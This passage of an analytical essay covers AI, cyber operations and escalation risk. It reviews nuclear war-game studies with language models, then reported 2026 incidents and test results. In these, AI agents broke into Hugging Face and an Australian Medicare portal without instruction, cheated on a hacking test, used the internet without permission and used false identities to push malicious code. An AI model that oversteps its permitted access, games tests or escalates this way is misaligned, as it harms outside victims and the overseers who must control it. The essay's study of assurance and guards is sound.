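Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation. In the relative peace since 1991, these operations have relieved pressure by giving leaders nonlethal options. In an acute crisis, cyber capabilities could instead push states towards war, a reversal Healey and Jervis call "escalation inversion".

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) defines stability as negative feedback, in which a push in one direction creates forces that oppose it. As a simple model, suppose that each side answers a hostile act with one g times as severe. As with k in a cascade of line failures, the exchange fades if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1. If a hundred exchanges fade in calm years, then g was below 1 in those years, but it could still rise above 1 once both sides have mobilized.

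A state that expects war has less to lose by using its best cyber weapons, and it may lose access to its targets if it waits. It may also mistake ordinary spying for preparation to attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes analysts' concern that this could happen if a state discovered an intruder in its nuclear command networks during a crisis. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), Gartzke and Lindsay argue that cyber operations usually do little on their own but could make war more likely in a nuclear crisis. An attacker with access to nuclear command systems has to keep that access secret, so the victim still believes its deterrent works and may refuse to back down when it should.

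Borghard and Lonergan's book also makes an exception for nuclear command systems, so the two camps mainly disagree about how far the danger extends beyond those systems. A national power grid is hard to classify because it is civilian, but losing it would frighten a government almost as much as losing a warning radar.

The historical record cannot settle how likely a cyber incident is to cause military escalation during an acute crisis between nuclear powers. Suppose researchers had records of 1,000 cyber incidents, none of which led to escalation, and only ten of which took place during such a crisis. If they treated all 1,000 as alike, they could say with 95% confidence that the escalation rate was below about 0.3%. Using only the ten crisis cases, they could say with the same confidence only that it was below about 26%. Adding another thousand peacetime incidents would not narrow the range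 for crises.

The record may also understate the danger of accidents, because state hackers choose their targets and timing, often to avoid a violent response. Nobody chooses when an accident happens, so a faulty update could black out a country at the most dangerous point in a standoff, when a sensible adversary would have left its grid alone.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that studies have found little link between cyberattacks and escalation, whether during conflicts or in peacetime. This is evidence against the view that cyberattacks cause escalation, but wars between nuclear powers are too rare for the findings to reveal much about them. Schneider's 2026 essay *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* still calls the field's understanding "rife with contradictory suppositions".

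In peacetime, the share of misread civilian failures that lead to military escalation is probably well below the illustrative one in twenty, but it could easily be higher than that in a severe crisis between nuclear powers.

### The missile that India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew about 124 kilometres beyond the border and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, though it damaged property.

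India's defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An inquiry then found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them. The air force later told a court that the crew knew the missiles' combat connectors were attached but failed to stop the launcher's commander from making an unsafe launch. A government's first explanation can therefore be misleading even when it is right that the event was an accident.

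Pakistan's air force tracked the missile and knew where it had come from, but not why India had fired it or whether more would follow. India said nothing publicly for two days, and Pakistan complained that nobody had warned it immediately. According to press reports based on unnamed sources, Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong.

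Pakistan had good reasons to wait. A single unarmed missile that hit nothing important was an unlikely way to start a war. The flight lasted less than seven minutes, so there was nothing left to intercept by the time leaders could meet. Relations were also calm by the two countries' standards, as their armies had recommitted to a ceasefire in Kashmir the year before. India's admission then gave Pakistan a way to protest without retaliating.

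This is the best available precedent for the shorter route, because the victim correctly identified the source but was unsure of the intent. An AI agent in a utility's network would be harder to explain as an accident, though, because states often break into each other's utilities on purpose, whereas a state would have no reason to fire a single unarmed missile at a field.

One case is also not enough to show that governments reliably stay calm. In May 2025, during a four-day conflict, India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. If the accidental launch had happened that week, Pakistan could reasonably have taken it for part of the attack. People can act quickly on a mistake in such conditions. In January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces and expected retaliation. A few hours later, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran for a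 cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

### Whether secure states take fewer risks with AI

Some governments might also automate more of their response. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2021 CNAS paper on AI and stability, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that whether a state does so depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

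A state that is sure its submarines would survive has little to gain from an algorithm that could launch missiles faster and much to lose if the algorithm is wrong, but one that fears losing its weapons in the first hour may accept the risk. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits this pattern, because Russia has weaker conventional forces and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He acknowledges that there is almost no direct evidence yet.

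He also gives several reasons why AI may not make nuclear war more likely:

- Leaders want to control escalation themselves, and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have reasons to keep unreliable algorithms away from nuclear launches.
- Software that recognizes a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think.
- AI may help find mobile missile launchers, but they can move before a strike arrives.
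- Tracking submarines would require huge numbers of sensors, along with better batteries and underwater communications.

The first reason is the weakest, because it assumes that frightened governments will be sensible. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter which, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the leadership did not respond. This fits Horowitz's main argument, since Soviet leaders feared a first strike would kill them. The war games also partly support him. Some vulnerable teams turned to automation, though teams with only a vulnerability were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario.

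Horowitz expects the greatest danger early on, when people trust a new technology more than they should. Later they may trust it too little, perhaps after accidents, until they learn from experience how well it works. If he is right, a military might be most likely to misuse AI warning software in its first few years of service, even if the software improves steadily.

The argument about confidence applies better to cyber defence than to the companies that run infrastructure. A utility adopts AI to save money or cope with a staff shortage, not because it fears a first strike. If it is confident that its engineers can restore power by hand, it may take more risks with AI, because a failure seems survivable. In cyber defence, a government that thinks one successful attack could destroy its grid has a reason to let software strike back automatically, while one that can restore power within a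 day can risk keeping a person in charge.

Second-strike confidence could also reduce e directly. A government that knows its forces will still be able to retaliate next week can wait for engineers to explain a blackout. This confidence helps mainly with the gravest decisions. It doesn't prevent a government from imposing sanctions or attacking a rival's power grid, and it may make such limited retaliation feel safer. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and an ally's promise of protection may or may not make them equally patient.

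### Language models in the role of leaders

Because real crises are rare and war games are slow, some researchers have used language models to play government leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes an early study, run by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, in which five models, including GPT-4, directed invented countries through invasions and cyberattacks. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, but violent or nuclear actions were rare. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025.

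*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is more relevant to premise 4 because its simulation included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played through 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Its opponent saw the action but could not tell that it was unintended.

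Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower but already extreme step, which an accident then escalated. Some models treated their own accidents as useful. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accident might persuade the opponent that it was willing to escalate unpredictably. India, by contrast, admitted its mistake in 2022.

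Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and never chose any of the eight options involving a concession. In the high-intensity war game with human teams, only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons. The gap is partly due to the rules, because the human teams wrote a single plan for each scenario, while the models played for up to 40 turns against an opponent and tried to win. GPT-5.2 lost all of its games against other models when there was no deadline. When there was one, it escalated much further and won 75% of its games.

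Payne cites a fairer comparison, a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. It too found the models significantly more aggressive. Estimating e from the behaviour of language models would therefore be a mistake. A model has no family in the target area, no voters to face and no generals who might refuse an order. It has also learned from decades of Cold War writing in which strategists discussed nuclear strikes as practical options. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

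The simulations may be more informative about the advice governments will receive. Payne writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could help them make decisions in a crisis. After a blackout, an official might ask a model how to respond and mention that the president will speak at midnight. If the model is as sensitive to deadlines as Payne's players were, that detail could make its advice more aggressive, even though the timing of the speech has no bearing on who caused the blackout.

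## The 2026 breaches by AI agents

In June and July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into a foreign government's website and a technology company's servers without being told to. These breaches are the closest thing so far to a real test of the argument. They mainly test its shorter route, in which an agent enters a foreign network without an outage happening first.

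### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July and spread through several groups of machines over the weekend. Hugging Face detected them the following week and told the public on Thursday 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials but that there was no sign of tampering with the public models.

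Hugging Face already knew that the intruder was an AI system. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, and its own AI tools reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days. The log showed what the intruder had done but didn't identify who was running it, a well-known company that had lost control of its own test. Hugging Face considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely available model without safeguards. It called the intruder an attacker and reported it to law enforcement, which was sensible given the evidence it had.

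On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led it to investigate. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach but could not identify whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models on 21 July. OpenAI had taken four days to recognize its own agents in an intrusion that Hugging Face had already described in public.

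OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognize its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

The agents were looking for answers to a test of hacking skill. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI later found that the intrusion had not improved the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly assumed that the test would also check their method. An investigator inferring the intruder's purpose from its behaviour would probably have guessed theft or espionage, since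 a sensible person would not break into a company for a test score.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis in August. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May or of its response after 19 July.

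### The Medicare statistics portal

The other breach happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June, US time, OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

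The agent read non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* explains that the portal is separate from the systems that hold individual claims and payments. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

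The Australian government did not notice the breach. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered it on 11 August during a review of old test runs that it had begun after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI then took 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

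On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a mailbox for public security tips at the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the problem nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI could have contacted someone more senior, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

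Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said his colleagues had contacted technical staff because they saw the breach as a technical matter, and he called this "not good enough".

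### How long the victims waited

The Medicare dates in the table are in Australian time, apart from OpenAI's own discovery in August.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim learned of the intrusion | Between 13 and 16 July | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI found its own role | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
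| Public learned the source | 21 July | 24 September |
| Time from entry until the victim knew the source | About 10 days | 84 days |

The press also reported 84 days for Medicare, but counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. With both dates in Australian time, the gap is 83 days, and nobody read the email for another day.

Australia's delay was longer than Hugging Face's but probably less dangerous. For at least five days in July, Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but not who was responsible for it, and a victim in that position may accuse the wrong party. Australia avoided that risk because it learned of the intrusion and its source from the same email.

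OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done until 53 of the 84 days had passed, so faster monitoring would have helped even more than a prompt email. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company also promised to notify victims immediately, even when it has only partial information.

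### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, saw similar behaviour when it tested the hacking skills of advanced agents in July. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or projects. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes one agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Investigators found that none of the 19 actions caused harm.

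Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this isn't a failure rate for products that people can buy. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of their abilities. According to Live Science, it had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which made them hard to complete as intended.

A very rough estimate from OpenAI's records is far lower. OpenAI reviewed billions of test and training runs, and has said that its agents affected dozens of outside parties. If that meant 100 incidents in two billion runs, the rate would be one in 20 million. This may be too low, because reviewers could have missed incidents and many runs may have given the agent no chance to reach anyone outside. Even at that rate, a company that ran ten billion tasks a year would have 500 incidents, so N, the yearly number of failures, can be large even if almost every run goes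 well.

In all three cases, agents overstepped after they failed to finish a task by permitted means. The Medicare portal had refused the agent's requests, and some of the British tasks were impossible as set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the Hugging Face intrusion, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A test with only solvable tasks would probably show less of this behaviour than ordinary work, where people often ask for things that are unavailable.

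### The breaches and the five premises

Neither breach satisfies premise 1 as worded, because no critical service relied on the agents. Nobody instructed the agents to carry out either breach, so both are control incidents under US guidance of October 2026. They establish the first step of the shorter route, because an agent entered a foreign government's system without orders.

The breaches don't support premise 2, because no essential service failed. In Australia, the separation between the portal and the payment systems would have limited the damage. But the breach barely tested that separation, because the agent was looking for statistics and had no reason to try to access the payment systems.

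The Hugging Face case gives premise 3 some support, because a competent victim with good logs mistook an accident for a deliberate attack. But the victim was a company, and it didn't publicly blame a state. The Medicare case involved a government, but it had no opportunity to make that mistake.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". The government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles nevertheless called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared to have been normal. The federal police had not opened an investigation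 because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans an AI safety regulator and a 2027 bill that would make companies report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review recommended only that officials consider a reporting duty, and set no start date. According to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, the government kept the review's findings private. Outsiders therefore can't read what the review concluded about why government systems missed the intruder.

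Premise 4 is about failures that a government misreads, and Australia did not misread this one, so its mild response is not evidence against the premise. The case shows only that a government may settle for an apology and new laws when it knows an intrusion was an accident and the company responsible is based in an allied country.

Both breaches pose a difficulty for premise 5 because they took place during OpenAI's internal training and testing. OpenAI later cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. That decision protected customers, but a check before release comes too late to prevent a breach during testing. Rules for companies that operate power grids would not have applied to either breach.

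### The same breach between rivals

There seems to be no public case of a company's agent breaking into a rival state's systems during a crisis, so how the two governments would behave is conjecture.

Suppose that during a standoff over Taiwan, an American company asks an agent to research electricity demand in China. A grid company's data portal blocks the agent's requests, and the agent breaks in. Such blocks might be more common in a crisis, because companies may shut out foreign visitors. Chinese defenders would also be watching more closely than Australia was in June, and might detect the intrusion within hours.

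Beijing could correctly trace an intrusion to an American company and still be wrong about the intent. If it then asked Washington for an explanation, the company might honestly reply that it knew nothing about the intrusion. OpenAI would have had to say the same about the Hugging Face breach on 17 July. Washington would pass on the denial, and the company would withdraw it three days later. Beijing would then have good reason to doubt the new explanation. India did not have this problem in 2022, because it could establish that it had fired the missile.

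An admission is also stronger evidence of an accident if it comes before the victim finds the intrusion. A spy agency has no reason to report an intrusion that nobody has found, so OpenAI's email to Australia was strong evidence of an accident. The same email would have been much weaker evidence if the victim had already caught the agent, because a spy would offer the same excuse. The Hugging Face admission falls in between, since the victim had found the intruder but had not publicly identified OpenAI. If a network is well guarded, the victim may find the intrusion while the company spends a month checking its facts, which would make a later admission less convincing.

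A company might also hesitate to write to a rival country's ministry without first asking its own government, although the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Albanese could speak to Altman directly, and an Australian committee questioned one of OpenAI's most senior executives 12 days after the public disclosure. A Chinese committee would be unlikely to get such access to an American company's executives during a standoff.

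The explanation would be even harder to accept if the agent belonged to a state body. The British institute is part of the UK government. If one of its test agents had entered a Russian utility, Britain could not have blamed private software, and Moscow would have been asked to believe that a government agency specializing in AI safety had let an agent loose by mistake.

The 2026 breaches may make such a claim easier to believe, because officials now know that agents do this. The breaches also make the claim a more useful cover story for spies.

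## What assurance can show about an AI system

Premise 5 assumes that somebody can show in advance that an AI system will behave acceptably. Engineers already do this for flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems, but their method depends on understanding how the system works, and nobody understands a large AI model that well. Companies can still get strong assurance for some uses of AI, mostly by making safety depend on something simpler than the model.

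### How engineers assure a conventional system

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the conventional process into eight steps. Their example is an autopilot, but the steps apply just as well to a controller that disconnects some customers when a grid is short of power, so that the rest can keep theirs:

1. Describe the environment, including the grid, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people who will run the controller.
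2. State what the controller must do, such as disconnecting 200 megawatts of demand within half a second when the grid's frequency drops too low.
3. Analyse the hazards, meaning the circumstances that could lead to harm. A broken sensor might report a low frequency when nothing is wrong.
4. Write safety requirements that deal with those hazards. For example, the controller must never act on one sensor alone.
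5. Validate the requirements by checking that they cover every hazard. A second sensor creates a new one, because the two may disagree, so the engineers go back to step 3.
6. Specify how the controller will work.
7. Build it, and verify that the specification and the finished program satisfy the safety requirements.
8. Set out the safety case, the structured argument that all this makes the controller acceptably safe for its intended use.

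Aviation has long used this process. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7, even though manufacturers verify their software with fairly elementary methods, mainly code reviews, automated checks of the code and testing. They trace the failures to step 5. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, a hazard that the requirements had not dealt with properly. Even a perfect way of verifying AI models would therefore not prevent failures at step 5, which has caused the most trouble in aircraft.

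A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. The main claim has to be specific because no system is dependable in every respect, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out. Engineers can then divide a claim such as "the controller will wrongly disconnect customers less than once in 100,000 hours" into smaller claims about the sensors, the program, and the staff.

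The people who build a system usually want its safety case to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want reviewers to write their doubts into the case as "defeaters", and they want the builders to refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. The people who verify a system should be more independent when the system is more dangerous.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The ranges in the table come from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a paper from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. The ranges apply to functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column gives how many realistic trials a function must complete without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it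 meets the level's minimum.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 30,000 |

Suppose a transformer would overload dangerously once a year without protection, and the company will tolerate one such accident in 500 years. The protection must cut the risk 500-fold, which requires SIL 2. For functions that work continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and even SIL 1 allows no more than one in 100,000 hours. The standard also sets development methods, which become stricter as the level rises, so a system cannot earn a level by passing trials alone.

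### Where the process breaks down for AI

An engineer can point to the line of code that makes a conventional controller disconnect a customer. In a neural network, training sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can say in detail how those weights lead to a particular action. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any system built on machine learning.

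General-purpose models make steps 1 to 5 harder, because their developers don't know where customers will use them. The same model might answer homework questions and rank alarms for a grid operator, and no developer could list the hazards of every possible use. A utility knows what it wants the model to do, so it can carry out those five steps itself. But it can't see inside the model, and the supplier knows little about the utility's grid, so neither has enough information to complete all eight steps.

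Hazard analysis also has to change. In one common method, analysts go through each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. In their longer report on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts such as "is a lie". For a control-room assistant, analysts would then ask what happens if it reports that it has checked a breaker when it has not.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways to make a system dependable: avoid faults, tolerate them, or recover from the failures they cause. Aircraft makers rely mainly on avoiding faults in their software. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI developers cannot do this at present and that systems containing AI should mainly tolerate faults instead. Most of the effort would then go into the equipment and software around the model. None of the company or government frameworks they examined took this approach.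 The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

### What testing can prove

It is tempting to skip all this and simply run the AI system for a long time. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

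e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, they would need 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, or about 3.4 years. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a failure rate ten times lower than that for systems in continuous use. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, they would need about 340,000 years.

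Testing many copies of a system at once saves time, but not enough to verify the highest reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

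Testing is more practical for AI that makes occasional decisions, because testers can simulate those decisions much faster than they occur. Butler and Finelli found that if a program handled only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the same target would take about 1.3 years of testing with one copy. For example, testers could run an assistant that recommends switching actions through three million simulated cases in 35 days, at one case per second. If it made no unsafe recommendations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million is unsafe.

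Someone still has to decide whether each recommendation was safe. If an engineer spent five minutes on each case, three million cases would take about 140 working years. A program could do it faster, but only if the company had good reason to trust its results. The company would then benefit more from running the program in the control room, where it could block unsafe actions as they arise.

The simulated cases must also resemble real use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. A perfect record at a utility in Norway, where most electricity comes from hydropower, may therefore be weak evidence of how the same assistant would perform in Texas.

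### Why an update weakens the evidence

The 3/n rule assumes that neither the system nor its conditions change. Strictly speaking, n returns to zero when the supplier replaces the model. Suppose a utility receives a new version every three months. Each version runs for about 2,190 hours, so even a record with no failures shows only that it fails less than once every 730 hours, or about once a month. A hundred utilities that used the same version and shared their records could show a rate below one in 73,000 hours, if their conditions were similar enough to combine.

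Most updates change only part of a model's behaviour, so the old version's test record is probably still useful evidence, but nobody can say how useful. Littlewood and Strigini note that a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time. A utility can preserve its test record by refusing updates, but it is then left with every known weakness in the old version.

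Repairs also help less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data showing that, in some large systems, about a third of the faults each appeared only once in roughly 5,000 years of use.

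Aircraft makers get around these limits by combining tests with knowledge of the design. Suppose engineers have examined a system and are 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing. The chance that it will run another 10n hours without failing is at least 96%, no matter how often a fault, if there is one, would cause failures. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a maker can use this to justify the first year of service with a feasible amount of testing, and then use that year's record to help justify the next.

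Most of this confidence comes from the examination. If the engineers had been only 50% confident beforehand, the same test would guarantee only about a 60% chance. With a large AI model, they have little basis for choosing either figure. A better model may well fail less often, but that doesn't let them show by how much.

### Letting a simple program check the AI

A common solution is to let the AI propose actions and have a simpler program, called a guard, block the unsafe ones. Engineers verify the guard in the conventional way and assume that the AI will sometimes be wrong. This works when checking an action is much easier than finding one.

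In a hypothetical example, four identical power lines supply a region that needs 900 megawatts. Each can carry 500 megawatts, and they share the load equally. An AI system plans maintenance and proposes which lines to disconnect. The guard's only rule is that the region must be able to lose any one of the remaining lines without overloading the others.

| Lines in service | Load on each | Load on each if one more fails | Guard's response |
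|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 225 MW | 300 MW | None needed |
| 3 | 300 MW | 450 MW | Allows the action |
| 2 | 450 MW | 900 MW | Blocks the action |

The AI may disconnect one line but not two. With two lines left, nothing would be overloaded yet, so a guard that checked only present loads would have allowed the second disconnection. The guard's effectiveness therefore depends on its rule, which somebody has to get right in steps 3 to 5.

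Control rooms already run this kind of calculation routinely for real grids, which have thousands of lines that share the load unequally. The guard can work without an explanation of why the AI proposed an action, but it must be the only route from the AI to the breakers, and the AI must not be able to change the guard's rules or line ratings. This goes further than the "bounded deployment" that Thapa and colleagues describe, because it adds a check that doesn't depend on a busy person's judgement.

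Suppose the AI makes 150 recommendations a day and one in 500 is unsafe, or about 110 a year. If the guard misses one in 1,000 of these, and its misses are unrelated to the AI's mistakes, one gets through about every nine years. Without the guard, an AI that made unsafe recommendations a tenth as often would still make about 11 a year.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a guard gives much weaker assurance if it needs AI to perceive its surroundings. A self-driving car's guard has to recognize pedestrians, and nobody can yet verify that software does so reliably. A guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted area needs only a conventional navigation system. A guard for grid switching is more like the drone's, because ordinary meters measure current and voltage directly.

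### What the guard misses

An action can be safe locally and still harm the wider system. Suppose two companies each own two of the four lines, and each has its own AI system and guard. At the same moment, each AI system proposes disconnecting one of its company's lines. Each guard calculates that three lines will remain and allows the action. But only two remain, so the next failure would put 900 megawatts on a line that can carry 500. Both guards worked correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, one that arises from the interaction of parts that each meet their requirements. The companies could prevent it by asking a regional coordinator to approve disconnections one at a time, but only if somebody has identified the hazard.

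The guard may also have a wrong model of the grid. If one of the four lines is already out of service but the guard's database has not been updated, the guard will again count three remaining lines when there are only two. Separate measurements might reveal the error by showing no current on the missing line. If the AI uses the same database, the error is a common-cause failure that affects both. Suppose that database errors cause 1% of the AI's unsafe recommendations and also cause the guard to approve them. With the earlier figures, at least one unsafe action would then get through every year, instead of one every nine years.

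Blocking an action isn't always safe. A guard that never let the AI disconnect many customers at once would have blocked the one action that could have contained the 2003 blackout. It also couldn't have helped if the AI had failed to propose disconnecting anyone. Engineers can write exceptions for emergencies, but each one makes the guard more complicated and harder to verify.

People are likely to switch off a guard that blocks too many safe actions, as Uber did with the emergency brake in its test car. Nuclear plants deal with this by putting a second control system between normal operation and emergency shutdown. It corrects most problems early, so the reliable but disruptive shutdown system is rarely needed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which a second AI system catches many of the first one's mistakes while the safety case relies only on the conventional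 guard.

A guard on the breakers also does not stop an AI agent from leaving through the internet connection. The equivalent safeguard is a filter that allows connections only to approved addresses. That rule is much simpler than any rule about power flows, but enforcing it against a capable agent is harder, as OpenAI found when one of its agents used the internet without permission in May 2026. The filter needs its own safety case that treats the agent as one of the hazards.

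### What proofs, benchmarks and red-teaming establish in 2026

Formal verification of a neural network proves mathematically that the network's output will stay within set limits for every input in a defined range. For example, suppose one unit in a network calculates 2x − y and replaces any negative result with zero. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, the result must be between 1 and 4. A verification tool can repeat this calculation through every layer. For a small network that controls a battery, it might prove that no reading within the normal range, including those nobody thought to test, can make the battery change its output by more than 10 megawatts at once.

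The method is hard to scale. If the next layer subtracts two values that are always equal, a tool that tracks only their ranges may allow for a large difference when the true difference is zero. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and exact methods can take far too long on large networks. In June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that proofs of robustness (that small changes to an input won't abruptly change the output) worked only for relatively simple systems, not for the object detector in a self-driving car. As of late 2026, there seems to be no public proof that a commercial language model will never recommend an unsafe switching action.

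Proving that an AI system is safe would require more than faster computers, because somebody would first have to define "unsafe" precisely for every situation that an operator might describe. A proof that a network is robust also doesn't show that its answers are correct, since a network that gives the same wrong answer to every similar input is still robust.

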